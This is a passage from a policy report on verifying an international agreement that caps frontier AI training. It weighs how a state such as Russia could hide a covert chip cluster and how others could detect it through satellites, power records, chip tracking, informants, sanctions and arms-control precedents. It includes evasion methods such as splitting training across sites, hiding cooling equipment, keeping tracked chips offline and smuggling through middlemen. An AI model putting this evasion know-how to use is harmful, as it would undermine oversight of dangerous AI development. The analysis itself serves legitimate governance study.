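A treaty that restricted research might slow this down. Parshall uses a rate of 1.5-fold a year under such a treaty, a figure from another researcher, Rahman. At that rate, the first job would still need about 300 chips after three years, and the second would take about eleven years to come within reach instead of four. An outside state could do its own research, but it has relied heavily on methods that others publish, so a ban among the leading countries would probably slow it too.

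These improvements also make very long runs pointless. A government with 16 chips could start today and finish a 10²⁴ FLOP run in five years. If it waited three years while algorithms improved threefold annually, it could then get the same result in 67 days. Parshall calculates that under a treaty, a run longer than about two years would not be worth starting. To complete 10²⁷ FLOP in that time, a state would need about 40,000 H100s at the chip speed assumed here.

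The project could spread its chips across many sites. In ordinary training, chips exchange updates constantly, so developers put them in the same building. With a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before sharing updates with the others. Scher and Thiergart describe 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each doing the work of one with 100,000. They argue that even if the split raised the cost by 30%, a state that wanted to break an agreement could easily afford it.

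### Satellites and heat

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100s, if nobody tries to hide them.

Cooling equipment is the main clue to a secret AI site. Ten thousand chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they normally need rows of cooling towers or large water chillers, which very few ordinary buildings of that size have. A site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled units like those on a hospital or hotel. One hundred chips fit in a shipping container with equipment much like an ordinary air conditioner.

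The 10-megawatt line is uncertain because it comes from a single study, in which a computer program searched satellite images for data centres. The program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it, the largest of which used 3.2 megawatts. An intelligence service with better images and trained analysts might find smaller sites. But the owners of the sites in the study had no reason to hide them, and a government that deliberately hid its data centre could make it harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if it were actively concealed.

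Thermal images can reveal some disguised sites, because a roof that hides cooling equipment from an ordinary camera still lets the heat escape. The company Satellite Vu advertises thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 metres that can show a data centre starting to operate. It sells them to investors who want to know whether a site has opened on time, so its customers already know where to look. Searching a whole country for 1.6 megawatts of heat is much harder, particularly if the project is inside a working factory that already gives off heat.

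Even a 160-megawatt load could have an innocent explanation. Scher and colleagues note that public satellite images show the power lines supplying large sites such as aluminium smelters, but the lines only show how much electricity a site could use. A large Siberian smelter draws more than a gigawatt, so 100,000 chips beside it would add less than a sixth to its load. To detect the chips, analysts would have to notice the new buildings and cooling equipment.

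Ukraine's strikes on Yandex are weak evidence that other states can find secret AI projects. Ukraine hit the sites of three supercomputers within four nights, but Yandex had publicised the machines and entered them in a world ranking.

### Electricity records

Electricity meters can reveal far smaller projects than satellites can. Parshall studied clusters of 16 chips, the largest that the MIRI draft lets people keep without declaring. Such a cluster uses about 20 times as much electricity as an average American home. It also runs day and night, whereas most businesses use much less electricity when they close. Among 796 commercial buildings with electricity records, only six had such a steady load and used at least twice as much power as the cluster.

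Utilities already search for customers like this. To find cannabis growers who were stealing power, BC Hydro in Canada compared the electricity entering parts of its network with what its meters recorded. Parshall estimates that each grower used 20 to 40 kilowatts, similar to what 16 AI chips use. The utility cut thefts by more than 80%.

A cluster behind the meter of a larger customer is harder to detect. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much electricity as the cluster for the extra load to go unnoticed. For the imaginary project, that means a factory with an average load of at least 8 megawatts. Investigators could list all such factories and inspect them, which is practical in a country that has accepted inspections.

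Foreign governments would not have the meter records in Russia or the right to visit the factories. Russian inspectors already visit flats that use more than 30–40% of their building's electricity, so the Russian government could probably find a private AI cluster, but it would not want to report its own. A foreign intelligence service could try to steal the records, but the project could keep its electricity use out of them by running its own generator. Parshall's results therefore help with checking parties to an agreement but are of little use against the Russian project.

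### Following the chips

The project needs chips, and other countries can watch the sellers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Many of the rest also have known owners, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million remain unaccounted for, a thousand times as many as the imaginary project would need.

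Smugglers have moved far larger quantities. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of China's total. One clue comes from customs records for 2024 and 2025, in which China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia but Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of such exports to China.

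At 2025 prices, 1,000 H100s would cost about $31 million, or 1% of that $3.2 billion gap, so nobody would find them by comparing trade statistics. A site with 100,000 H100s would need $3.1 billion worth of chips, almost as much as the entire gap. Even so, a gap in the statistics shows only that servers have gone missing. It took researchers months or years to estimate China's total, and they still do not know where most of the chips are.

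Scher and Thiergart nevertheless recommend tracking chips rather than looking for secret data centres. They think a state with 5,000 chips could probably hide them, since they would use only about 6 megawatts, and that several such sites could train a model together. Tracking relies on there being few chipmakers. It does not need Russia's consent, but it needs help from every country where Russian buyers might buy chips, including China. It also cannot recover chips Russia already has.

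If chip tracking worked perfectly, other states would only need to look for chips that were already missing when it began. Those chips would gradually wear out, but the project would need them for only a month to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Tracking would be much more effective against a project that needed tens of thousands of new chips and years of replacements.

### Interception and informants

An intelligence service might intercept an order for servers, a message about their delivery or the data that passes between sites training a model together. It might also recruit an engineer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) adds that news reports, social media and suppliers of other data centre equipment could provide information. Unlike a satellite, a single informant could reveal both the location and the purpose of the project.

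Even North Korea has trouble keeping secrets. Daily NK's *N. Korea ramps up cyber offensive* (2025) reported that Kim Jong Un had ordered the military intelligence service to set up "Research Center 227" for hacking with AI. If the report is right, outsiders learned the centre's purpose from human sources long before satellites could have seen any sign of its work, though they did not learn how many chips it had.

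Such cases make intelligence agencies look more effective than they are, because the projects that nobody discovered are missing from the record. Soviet officials hid the scale of their biological weapons programme until a defection in 1989, although it employed tens of thousands of people. Running 1,000 chips might take only a few dozen people, who would have less to gain and far more to fear from talking than staff at an AI company in California.

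### Methods that need the target's consent

*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024), an early list of ten methods, separates those that need little or no access to the suspected state from those that depend on its approval or on special hardware. The first group contains remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Energy monitoring belongs there only if outsiders can estimate a site's consumption from its power lines or heat, because Parshall's more precise method needs data from inside the grid.

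Later proposals rely mostly on cooperation. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the measures in eight of them, including *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) by Harack and colleagues. By their count, that proposal has nine kinds of measure for facilities inspectors already know about, such as cameras, surprise inspections and cryptographic proof of what a chip has computed. It has five for finding hidden facilities: satellites, aircraft, power monitoring, whistleblower protection, and interviews and other human intelligence. The first nine would be useful between the United States and China if both agreed to them, but none would work at a Russian factory that kept inspectors out.

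Scher and Thiergart are optimistic that governments could verify many agreements on AI, even soon. Their conclusion is more impressive because they assume a well-equipped state that tries to cheat, as in the imaginary project. But they also assume strong political support and some participation by the countries under scrutiny, and the state running the imaginary project would not participate.

A manufacturer could install monitoring devices inside chips before a smuggler bought them. One design checks a chip's location by timing how quickly it answers a trusted server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Warsaw gets an answer within two milliseconds of sending a request, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. A state could evade this check by keeping its chips offline. The manufacturer would then know that the chips had stopped responding,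 but not where they were. The state might also extract the secret key that identifies a chip and use it to answer the server from somewhere else.

A chip with an expiring licence would be more of an obstacle, since a state could not defeat it by disconnecting it. But the protection would have to withstand attack by a government laboratory with physical possession of the chip. Russia's present chips would lack security that strong, and Scher and Thiergart expect that designing new chips with stronger security and producing enough of them to matter would take two to five years.

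| Method | Needs the target's consent? | 1,000 chips at one site | 100,000 chips at one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and heat images | No | Would probably miss them | Would probably find them, though concealment is possible |
| Low-flying aircraft | Yes, or a risky secret flight | Little better than satellites | Useful for confirming a suspicion |
| Electricity records | Yes, unless spies steal them | Could find them | Could find them |
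| Chip and customs records | No, but sellers must help | Could easily miss them | Would probably show a large loss, not its location |
| Interception and informants | No | Depends on luck | Much better chances, because more people are involved |
| Inspection | Yes | Unavailable | Unavailable |
| Location checks in chips | Yes, in practice | Might show that chips are missing | The same |

### Which projects would come to light

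Other governments would probably notice 100,000 chips at a single site, most likely during the many months it takes to build a campus with its own power supply and cooling plant. An outside state could not expect to complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run this way without raising suspicion. If the United States and China saw no such sites, they would have fairly good evidence that no outside state was about to overtake them with a single giant data centre.

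It is harder to judge whether anyone would notice 20 sites with 5,000 chips each. Satellites might miss every one, since each would be below the 10-megawatt line. But the state would have to buy $3 billion of chips and staff all 20 sites, and one supplier or engineer who talked could expose the whole network. Other governments would probably learn that something was going on before they knew where. China has illegally obtained several hundred thousand advanced chips, but Russia, Iran and North Korea have not shown that they can get anything close to 100,000. That is a better reason than surveillance to doubt that any of those three has such a network today.

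The 1,000-chip project could easily finish its month of training before anyone noticed. At first that would matter little, because its 10²⁴ FLOP model would have a quarter of the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, which anyone has been able to download since January 2025. Russia would get more from running and adapting stronger open-weight models on the same chips, and foreign governments might learn of that only from a cyberattack or an informant. The project would become much more dangerous if a treaty held the leading countries' models at their present level for several years while algorithms kept improving.

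Evidence about a project of this size would often be thin. The draft treaty allows parties to act on credible evidence, and a satellite image of a 160-megawatt site with rows of cooling towers might satisfy most of them. For 1,000 chips in an old factory, they might have only one engineer's account and a photograph of an ordinary roof. American officials might think that justified sanctions or even an attack, while Chinese officials might suspect a pretext.

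## Russia: sanctions and broken arms control

Other governments have imposed nearly 24,000 sanctions on people and organisations linked to Russia since it began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 (Livingstone, 2026, *US tech found in Russian ballistic missiles*). None came from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Russia also has about as many nuclear weapons as the United States, so other states have avoided fighting it directly and have relied on sanctions, export controls and help for Ukraine. If Russia refused an AI agreement, they would probably have to rely on similar pressure.

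### Three aims of sanctions

Sanctions can be meant to change a government's decision, reduce what it can do, or signal disapproval. They can fail at one of these and still achieve another.

Sanctions have not changed Russia's decision to fight. Russia invaded Ukraine even though Western governments had threatened severe sanctions, and its drones were still attacking Kyiv in November 2026. Oil exports help pay for the war. They earned Russia $11.0 billion in November 2025, the lowest monthly figure since the war began, according to Dodonov, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2025), in *Russian Oil Tracker*. Dodonov and colleagues (2026) calculated that they earned $13.8 billion in July 2026, although attacks on refineries had reduced sales of oil products. Russia might have gone further without sanctions, but nobody can check that.

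The threat of sanctions has worked better on Russia's suppliers than on Russia itself. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) reports that Indian companies sold Russia between $1 million and $10 million a month of certain sensitive goods, mainly electronics, in 2023, and $137 million in August 2024. A senior US Treasury official had reportedly warned Indian banks in July that they could face sanctions, and in September sales fell to $7 million. Many banks would lose far more by being cut off from the dollar than they earn from Russian customers, whereas the Russian government considers the war vital and will accept much greater losses.

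States signalled strong disapproval at first. In March 2022, 141 states voted in the UN General Assembly to deplore Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the United States, the EU and ten other governments restricted exports. But when Ukraine and its European allies put a resolution to the Assembly in February 2025, it got only 93 votes, and the United States voted against it.

American enforcement has also been light. Between January 2025 and November 2026 the US Commerce Department fined companies a total of $5.6 million over exports to Russia, according to YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026). In the same period it fined two companies $347 million over exports to China. The official in charge of export controls told Congress that his bureau's penalties had risen more than 18-fold from 2024 to 2025, but few of them concerned Russia.

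### The fall and recovery of chip imports

Sanctions have done the most to reduce Russia's capability, and the main evidence is customs data. The KSE Institute, a Ukrainian research centre, tracks 50 types of goods that Russia needs for its weapons, from integrated circuits to machine tools. Its researchers Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock found that Russia's imports of these goods fell immediately after the invasion to well under half of their earlier average. Chinese suppliers had partly restored them by late 2022. In the second edition of the tracker, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) found that imports were still below pre-war levels, even though the war had increased Russia's need for these goods.

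Russia's customs records cast doubt on how well the controls worked. Reuters bought records for April to October 2022 and found at least $2.6 billion of imported computer parts and electronics, including $777 million of products from American companies, as The Moscow Times' *Russia Sources Sanctions-Busting $2.6B in Tech Since Invading Ukraine* reported. The declared value of chip imports had risen sharply, although the Commerce Department estimated that Russia's access to chips had fallen by nearly 70%. Nikkei Asia examined 3,292 large chip shipments from 2022 and found that about 70% contained American brands, according to Re: Russia (2023). Russia imported chips worth $1.7 billion in what appears to be the first nine months of 2023, according to Bloomberg figures relayed by the Georgian broadcaster Rustavi 2.

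The difference comes partly from the data. The KSE Institute uses what other countries report selling to Russia, but the United Arab Emirates, a known transit point, publishes no detailed figures, and China and Hong Kong appear to under-report. Russian records include more of this trade, but they give its value in dollars, including middlemen's markups, so the recorded value can rise even when the number of chips falls.

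Estimates of how much of its lost imports Russia has replaced also depend on whether researchers count products or their total value. Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), in *Working Around Sanctions*, found that countries outside the sanctions had fully replaced the lost supply of two-thirds of strategic products. The total value of imports could still be much lower than before if the remaining third included the most valuable products.

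Few countries can make advanced chips, and integrated circuits have been among the hardest imports for Russia to replace. Before the war Russia bought most of them from the Netherlands, and it seems to have stockpiled them, since purchases jumped from about $20 million a month in 2021 to $63 million that December. Hong Kong later became the main source, but its sales have hardly made up for the lost Dutch supplies. Russia found it easier to replace bearings, which many countries can make, and optical parts, turning to suppliers in countries such as Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand.

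Outsiders have had less data on Russia's imports since the end of 2024. The Insider's *Covering their trail* found that 180 categories of high-tech goods had disappeared from Russian customs data for 2025, though the importers were still in business. Even so, The Insider counted more than $5.7 billion of sanctioned imports in the first three months of that year.

### What Russia pays

In 2025 Russia paid Chinese sellers about four times as much for war-critical goods as their other customers did, a premium of about 300%. Risinger and Hilgenstock found that this premium had doubled in 2023, when Chinese sales to Russia took off, and then kept growing. Across all its suppliers, however, Russia paid less than 50% above world prices for most of the war. Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that these figures depend heavily on method. Russia may also buy more expensive versions of some products, since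 it already paid China a premium in 2021.

A price premium matters most when a buyer needs large quantities of an expensive product. The table below applies the 300% premium to the 2025 price of an H100 and compares the result with Russia's oil export revenue in July 2026.

| H100s | Usual cost | Cost at four times the price | Time to earn it from oil exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $31 million | $124 million | 7 hours |
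| 10,000 | $310 million | $1.2 billion | 3 days |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | $12.4 billion | 4 weeks |

The Russian state receives only part of the oil money and has a war to pay for. It could still easily afford 1,000 chips at this price, and probably 10,000. A cluster of 100,000 would be a serious expense, but finding a seller with that many chips would be harder than paying for them.

### Western parts in new weapons

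On 12 August 2026 Ukraine shot down a Geran-4, a jet-powered attack drone. It contained at least 98 foreign components, 76 of them American (Shumlianskyi 2026, *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology*). Of the twelve parts with readable dates, seven were from 2026, three from 2025 and two from 2024 (Yurchenko 2026, *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine*). One timing chip, made by an American company in March 2026, went from the production line into a drone in about five months.

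These findings come from Ukrainian military intelligence, and Ukraine wants tighter sanctions, but old stockpiles don't easily explain the dates. The manufacturers that replied to Yurchenko said they had stopped dealing with Russia but did not explain how the parts got there. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, said such parts usually pass through three or four middlemen. Livingstone reports that Russia can replace these middlemen almost as quickly as other governments sanction them.

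A count of parts is a poor measure of military effect. Russia makes more than 100 ballistic and other high-speed missiles a month, so the controls have not stopped production. Without the controls, Russia might have made more missiles or made them more cheaply.

### Would AI chips be easier to deny?

The drones use ordinary chips, which are very hard to control. In August 2026 Russia was trying to build 11,000 strike drones in a month, according to TechRadar's *Russia is racing to build eleven thousand strike drones this month*. If each drone uses about 100 foreign parts, Russia would need 1.1 million. That is a tiny share of the roughly one trillion chips and other semiconductors sold worldwide each year, and many of them weigh less than a gram.

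AI accelerators, the chips used to train large models, should be easier to deny because few companies make them. Russia's difficulty in replacing integrated circuits suggests that controls work better where there are few producers. Accelerators are also expensive enough for a manufacturer to track each one, and a server that holds eight of them weighs over 100 kilograms. A state needs thousands of working accelerators, with the right networking equipment and software.

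But Russia has already evaded these controls on a large scale. Between April and August 2024, an Indian pharmaceutical company, Shreya Life Sciences, sent Russia 1,111 of Dell's most advanced AI servers. Lin, Srivastava and colleagues (2024), in *How Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips*, confirmed from trade data that 998 of the servers contained H100s. At eight chips each, those servers hold 7,984 H100s, with more than five times the capacity of Yandex's three supercomputers. Together, the chips could complete a training run at the MIRI draft treaty's ceiling in less than four days. The exports were worth about $300 million and were legal in India, according to TechSpot. Two Russian trading companies bought the servers, and it is not clear who uses them now.

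This trade then seems to have shrunk. CNews, citing the Russian company Kodik, reports that deliveries of servers with graphics chips fell from thousands in 2024 to tens in 2026, while delivery times grew from two months to six. The Indian shipments coincided with the surge that ended after the warning to Indian banks, and the server sales were large enough to account for much of that surge. The warning may therefore have closed Russia's best route for AI chips. In November 2026 Putin described complex components, electricity and power grids as bottlenecks in the technology race, according to a Russian summary of a Reuters report.

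Smaller shipments have continued despite the sanctions. In December 2026 the Finnish broadcaster Yle reported that at least 300 companies had sent Russia Nvidia products worth at least $108 million. Most had done so only once, so blacklisting them afterwards would achieve little (Morales, *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia*, 2026). The middlemen were in the Emirates, Thailand, Serbia, China and Finland (AIAIAI.FYI, *Yle probe finds 300+ firms shipped $108 million of Nvidia chips*, 2026). Yle's total is less than half the value of the Indian servers alone, so it probably leaves out Nvidia chips inside other companies' machines.

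Some of the Nvidia parts were Jetson modules, small computers that can run AI on board a drone. Ukraine has found them in the wreckage of Russian weapons. The modules are useless for training a frontier model, and an agreement that counted only accelerators would not restrict them.

A short gap in the controls also matters more for AI chips than for drone parts. Russia loses drones every day and needs a constant supply of parts, so controls that block half the supply could reduce the number of attacks. But it can use an AI chip for years, so chips bought during a gap remain useful long after the gap closes. Five months of exports from India gave Russia more accelerators than it is publicly known to have bought in all previous years.

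### China as supplier and possible party

China supplied 25–30% of Russia's imports of war-critical goods before the war and now supplies 75–85%. China also makes complete assemblies. Shumlianskyi reports that Chinese manufacturers build flight computers for the Geran-4 and Geran-5 specifically for the Russian factory, partly with Western chips. Russia has almost no other supplier of machine tools left. China therefore has more economic power over Russia than any Western government does, but it has not used that power to end the war.

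If China joined an agreement that banned sales of AI chips to outside states, Russia would lose access to Huawei's chips, its most promising alternative to Nvidia's. China could also stop smuggled American chips from being resold to Russia. Roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents are thought to have reached China illegally. If 1% of them were resold this way, Russia would get 6,600, nearly as many as it got from India.

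Beijing would give up fairly little under such a ban. Chinese developers want more AI chips than they can get, and China could go on selling Russia machine tools and drone parts. The ban is therefore easier to imagine than Chinese sanctions over Ukraine. But the government would have to police its own traders, who have a strong reason to cheat when a buyer pays four times the usual price. It would also have to restrict open-weight models, because Russian companies already build on Chinese ones.

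China might also use exemptions to do Russia a favour. If China's relations with the United States worsened, it could send a few thousand chips to a Russian research centre, a shipment that would be easy to hide and valuable to the centre. The United States would then have to decide whether to abandon an agreement with China over a shipment to Russia.

### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

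Russia might instead accept an AI agreement. Its record in nuclear arms control includes years of successful inspections as well as serious breaches.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice and permanently monitored one missile factory in each country from outside. The ban had no end date, but the right to inspect ended in 2001.

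In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, later identified as the 9M729. Russia at first denied that the missile existed, then acknowledged it but said its range was just under the ban's 500-kilometre threshold. Treaty inspections had ended, so the United States relied on national technical means, such as satellites, and it did not publish all its evidence. Its NATO allies accepted the accusation in 2018, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

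Russia also accused the United States of breaches, saying that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The United States replied that they could fire only defensive interceptors. Sixteen days after leaving the treaty, it tested a cruise missile from the same family of launcher, the Mark 41. The Pentagon said that this version differed from the one in Romania. The test showed that Russia's concern was reasonable, though it did not prove that the United States had broken the treaty.

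The INF Treaty also ended partly because of China, which had never joined and had built hundreds of missiles in the banned range. The American government gave this as another reason to leave. The treaty on missile defences had likewise come under strain from a state that had never signed it.

After the withdrawal, Russia promised not to be the first to deploy such missiles. In November 2024 it fired an intermediate-range ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and in August 2025 it said it no longer felt bound by the promise.

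### New START

New START came into force in February 2011. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, and allowed each country 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, for example, the inspectors picked a missile and the hosts opened its nose so the inspectors could count the warheads, which stayed under a cover to protect secrets. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic interrupted them in March 2020. They also exchanged thousands of notifications about moving or changing their weapons.

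The war in Ukraine then stopped the inspections from resuming. In August 2022 Russia refused to readmit American inspectors, complaining that Western flight and visa restrictions prevented its own inspectors from reaching the United States. American officials denied this. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He said it was absurd to admit American inspectors when the West was helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases. One of Russia's older complaints was that it could not confirm that the United States had really disabled some launch tubes and bombers it no longer counted under the treaty.

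In Arms Control Today's *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (2024), Mallory Stewart, then the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, said that the two sides had been making progress on each other's complaints before the pandemic, and that Russia was using the treaty as "some sort of blackmail" to end support for Ukraine. Russia also blocked meetings of the commission that handled disputes. In September 2023, the United States proposed talks on a successor treaty. Russia refused three months later, citing American support for Ukraine.

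Stewart also said that, according to US intelligence, Russia had not exceeded the treaty's limits at the end of 2023, even though it had stopped the inspections. Russia may have stayed within the limits because building more weapons would have been expensive and the United States could have done the same. Without inspections, however, the Americans were less sure of their assessment.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did too. It expired on 5 February 2026, which left no treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals. Trump called for a new and better treaty instead of an extension. Russia said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did, but this was a political commitment without inspections. In November Trump, Putin and Xi promised a dialogue on nuclear risks.

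New START worked for nine years because both countries had similar arsenals and the same right to inspect. The MIRI draft would not give Russia equal status or its own inspectors, since American and Chinese officials would do most of the checking. New START's collapse also shows that a dispute over something else can end inspections that both sides had found useful. If Russia accepted inspectors of its AI facilities, it could expel them during the next crisis, after receiving whatever other states gave it for joining.

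### Russia's position on AI rules

Russia says the UN should lead on international AI rules and states should agree on them by consensus. When the Security Council first debated AI, in July 2023, Russia's representative questioned whether the subject belonged there and said experts should discuss it first, perhaps for several years. Later that year, Putin called a Western monopoly on AI unacceptable and dangerous. On weapons, Russia maintains that existing law is enough, and it blocked a mandate to negotiate in Geneva.

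Russia has some reasons to join an agreement on frontier AI. It is far behind, so a limit on the largest training runs would hold back the United States and China much more than Russian companies. It might also gain legal access to supervised chips, instead of having to buy chips through middlemen. The Kremlin wants others to treat Russia as an equal of the United States and China, as they did in Shenzhen, and a seat on the agreement's council would help. It may also fear that more advanced AI would let the United States find Russian submarines or disrupt Russia's nuclear command.

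Russia also has strong reasons to stay out. Inspectors at Russian data centres might learn about military work. American governments have left several treaties that Russia valued, and access to chips would be easy to withdraw in a later dispute. Moscow could withhold its signature in hope of concessions on Ukraine, as Stewart says it did with New START. It might also hope to catch up if the United States and China slowed down without it.

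Russia is more likely to join an agreement limiting giant AI training runs than one restricting autonomous drones, provided that it gets chips or status in return and that its consent does not depend on a settlement in Ukraine. Its main military uses of AI do not rely on frontier models. Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Policies for Defense and Security*, describe battlefield programs that work out coordinates from drone video or calculate artillery fire. These need much less computing power than training a large language model. Russia could give up giant training runs, which it cannot afford anyway, without changing how it fights in Ukraine, but it would lose far more from a rule on autonomous drones.

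## Iran and North Korea: inspection, sanctions and the nuclear treaty

Unlike Russia, Iran and North Korea cannot veto UN sanctions against themselves. The Security Council has imposed sanctions on both, and Israel and the United States have twice bombed Iran. The main purpose of the sanctions and bombing was to uphold the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which has limited the spread of nuclear weapons since 1970. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. As far as anyone knows, Iran has not, but since June 2025 inspectors have been unable to say where its most highly enriched uranium is.

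### The treaty's bargain and the inspectors' powers

The NPT lets the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France keep nuclear weapons, which all five had tested before 1967. In return, they promise to negotiate disarmament. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, and they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy. Many governments complain that the five have not disarmed, but about 190 states have joined the treaty. A party can leave on the same grounds as in the MIRI draft, but with only three months' notice.

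A party without nuclear weapons must declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors check the declaration by weighing containers, taking samples, sealing stores and installing cameras. They aim to notice quickly if enough material for a bomb goes missing. For highly enriched uranium, the agency sets that amount at 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

These checks work only if the declaration is complete. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places, often at 24 hours' notice. But states can choose whether to accept it, and Iran has applied it only for a few years at a time.

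The United States has been lenient towards the three nuclear-armed states that never joined the NPT. It imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan after their tests in 1998, but lifted most of them in 2001, when it wanted help in Afghanistan. In 2008 it persuaded other suppliers to allow nuclear trade with India. Israel has never faced comparable sanctions. A state that stayed outside an AI agreement could hope for similar leniency if a major power needed its help with something else.

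### How the 2015 deal lengthened Iran's breakout time

Iran has been a party to the NPT since 1970. In 2002 an opposition group exposed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz, and in 2009 Western governments exposed another inside a mountain at Fordow. The Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium in 2006 and imposed sanctions when it refused. In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the EU. The deal was a political commitment, although the Security Council endorsed it.

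Natural uranium contains about seven atoms of uranium-235 in every thousand. Centrifuges enrich it by removing the other atoms, and most of the work comes at the start. The table tracks those seven atoms through enrichment, ignoring losses. The last column assumes that the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235.

| Share of uranium-235 | Atoms remaining out of 1,000 | Work done towards 90% |
|---|---|---|
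| 0.7% (natural) | 1,000 | None |
| 3.67% (power reactor fuel) | 191 | About 60% |
| 20% | 35 | About 90% |
| 60% | 12 | About 97% |
| 90% (weapons-grade) | 8 | 100% |

The deal set limits on the level of enrichment, the stockpile and the machines:

- Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67% for 15 years.
- Its stockpile could contain no more than about 203 kg of enriched uranium, also for 15 years. It had about 10,000 kg before the deal and shipped most of it to Russia.
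- For 10 years it could enrich uranium with only 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type. It had installed about 19,000 in total.
- It had to fill the core of its unfinished reactor at Arak with concrete, because the reactor could have produced plutonium for weapons.

Before the deal, American officials estimated that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in two to three months. The deal extended this breakout time to about a year, which matches a rough calculation in separative work units, the units engineers use to measure enrichment. Making that much weapons-grade uranium takes about 5,400 units starting from natural uranium, but using the permitted stockpile would save about 1,000. One of the old centrifuges does roughly 0.9 units a year, so 5,060 of them would need just under 12 months to do the remaining 4,400.

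Inspectors could visit Natanz every day, and electronic monitors continuously measured the enrichment level. The IAEA also tracked uranium from the mills and centrifuge parts from the workshops, so a secret plant would have needed a secret supply of both. If Iran kept inspectors out of a suspicious site, a commission of the deal's eight participants could order access within 24 days. An order needed only five votes, so Iran, Russia and China could not block one together. The IAEA (2025) estimated the cost of monitoring the deal and applying the Additional Protocol at €10.4 million a year, roughly the price of 400 H100 AI chips.

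The deal also prevented a veto from blocking the return of sanctions. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the Security Council had 30 days to vote to keep the sanctions lifted. Any permanent member, including the one that had complained, could veto that vote, and the old sanctions would then return. This "snapback" allowed one Western government to restore UN sanctions against the wishes of Russia and China.

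### The American withdrawal and Iran's response

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to its limits. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. The United States then threatened to penalise foreign companies that did business with Iran. Most large European firms left Iran, though their governments still supported the deal.

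Iran stayed within the limits for more than a year before first exceeding them in July 2019. It began enriching uranium to 20% in January 2021 and stopped applying the Additional Protocol that February. In April, days after an explosion at Natanz that Iran blamed on Israel, it started enriching to 60%. The September 2021 figures come from Punja's *IAEA again highlights Iranian nuclear concerns*, and those for June 2025 from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

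| Date | Enriched uranium | Highest level | Estimated breakout time | Inspectors' access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2015 | About 10,000 kg | 5%, after 20% until January 2014 | 2–3 months | Declared nuclear sites |
| May 2018 | 124 kg | 3.67% | About 12 months | Declared sites, uranium mills and centrifuge workshops |
| September 2021 | 2,441 kg | 60% (10 kg) | About 1 month | Declared sites |
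| 13 June 2025 | 9,875 kg | 60% (441 kg) | Under a week | Declared sites |
| November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Bushehr power plant only |

The 441 kg of 60% uranium contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's measure. JINSA's *Iran Nuclear Tracker September 2025 Quarterly Update* (2025), from a group that favours close military ties between the United States and Israel, put the number at more than 11 and calculated that Iran could have enriched all the uranium to 90% in less than a month. Enriching enough for one bomb from 60% to 90% takes only about 130 units of separative work. Even the 5,060 old centrifuges that the deal allowed could have done that in ten days, and by 2025 Iran had many more centrifuges, and better ones. Iran would still have needed to turn the uranium into a working weapon, which could take months or longer.

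### What the strikes of June 2025 destroyed

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran was violating its inspection agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet. The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. Israel and the United States both said they were preventing Iran from building a nuclear bomb.

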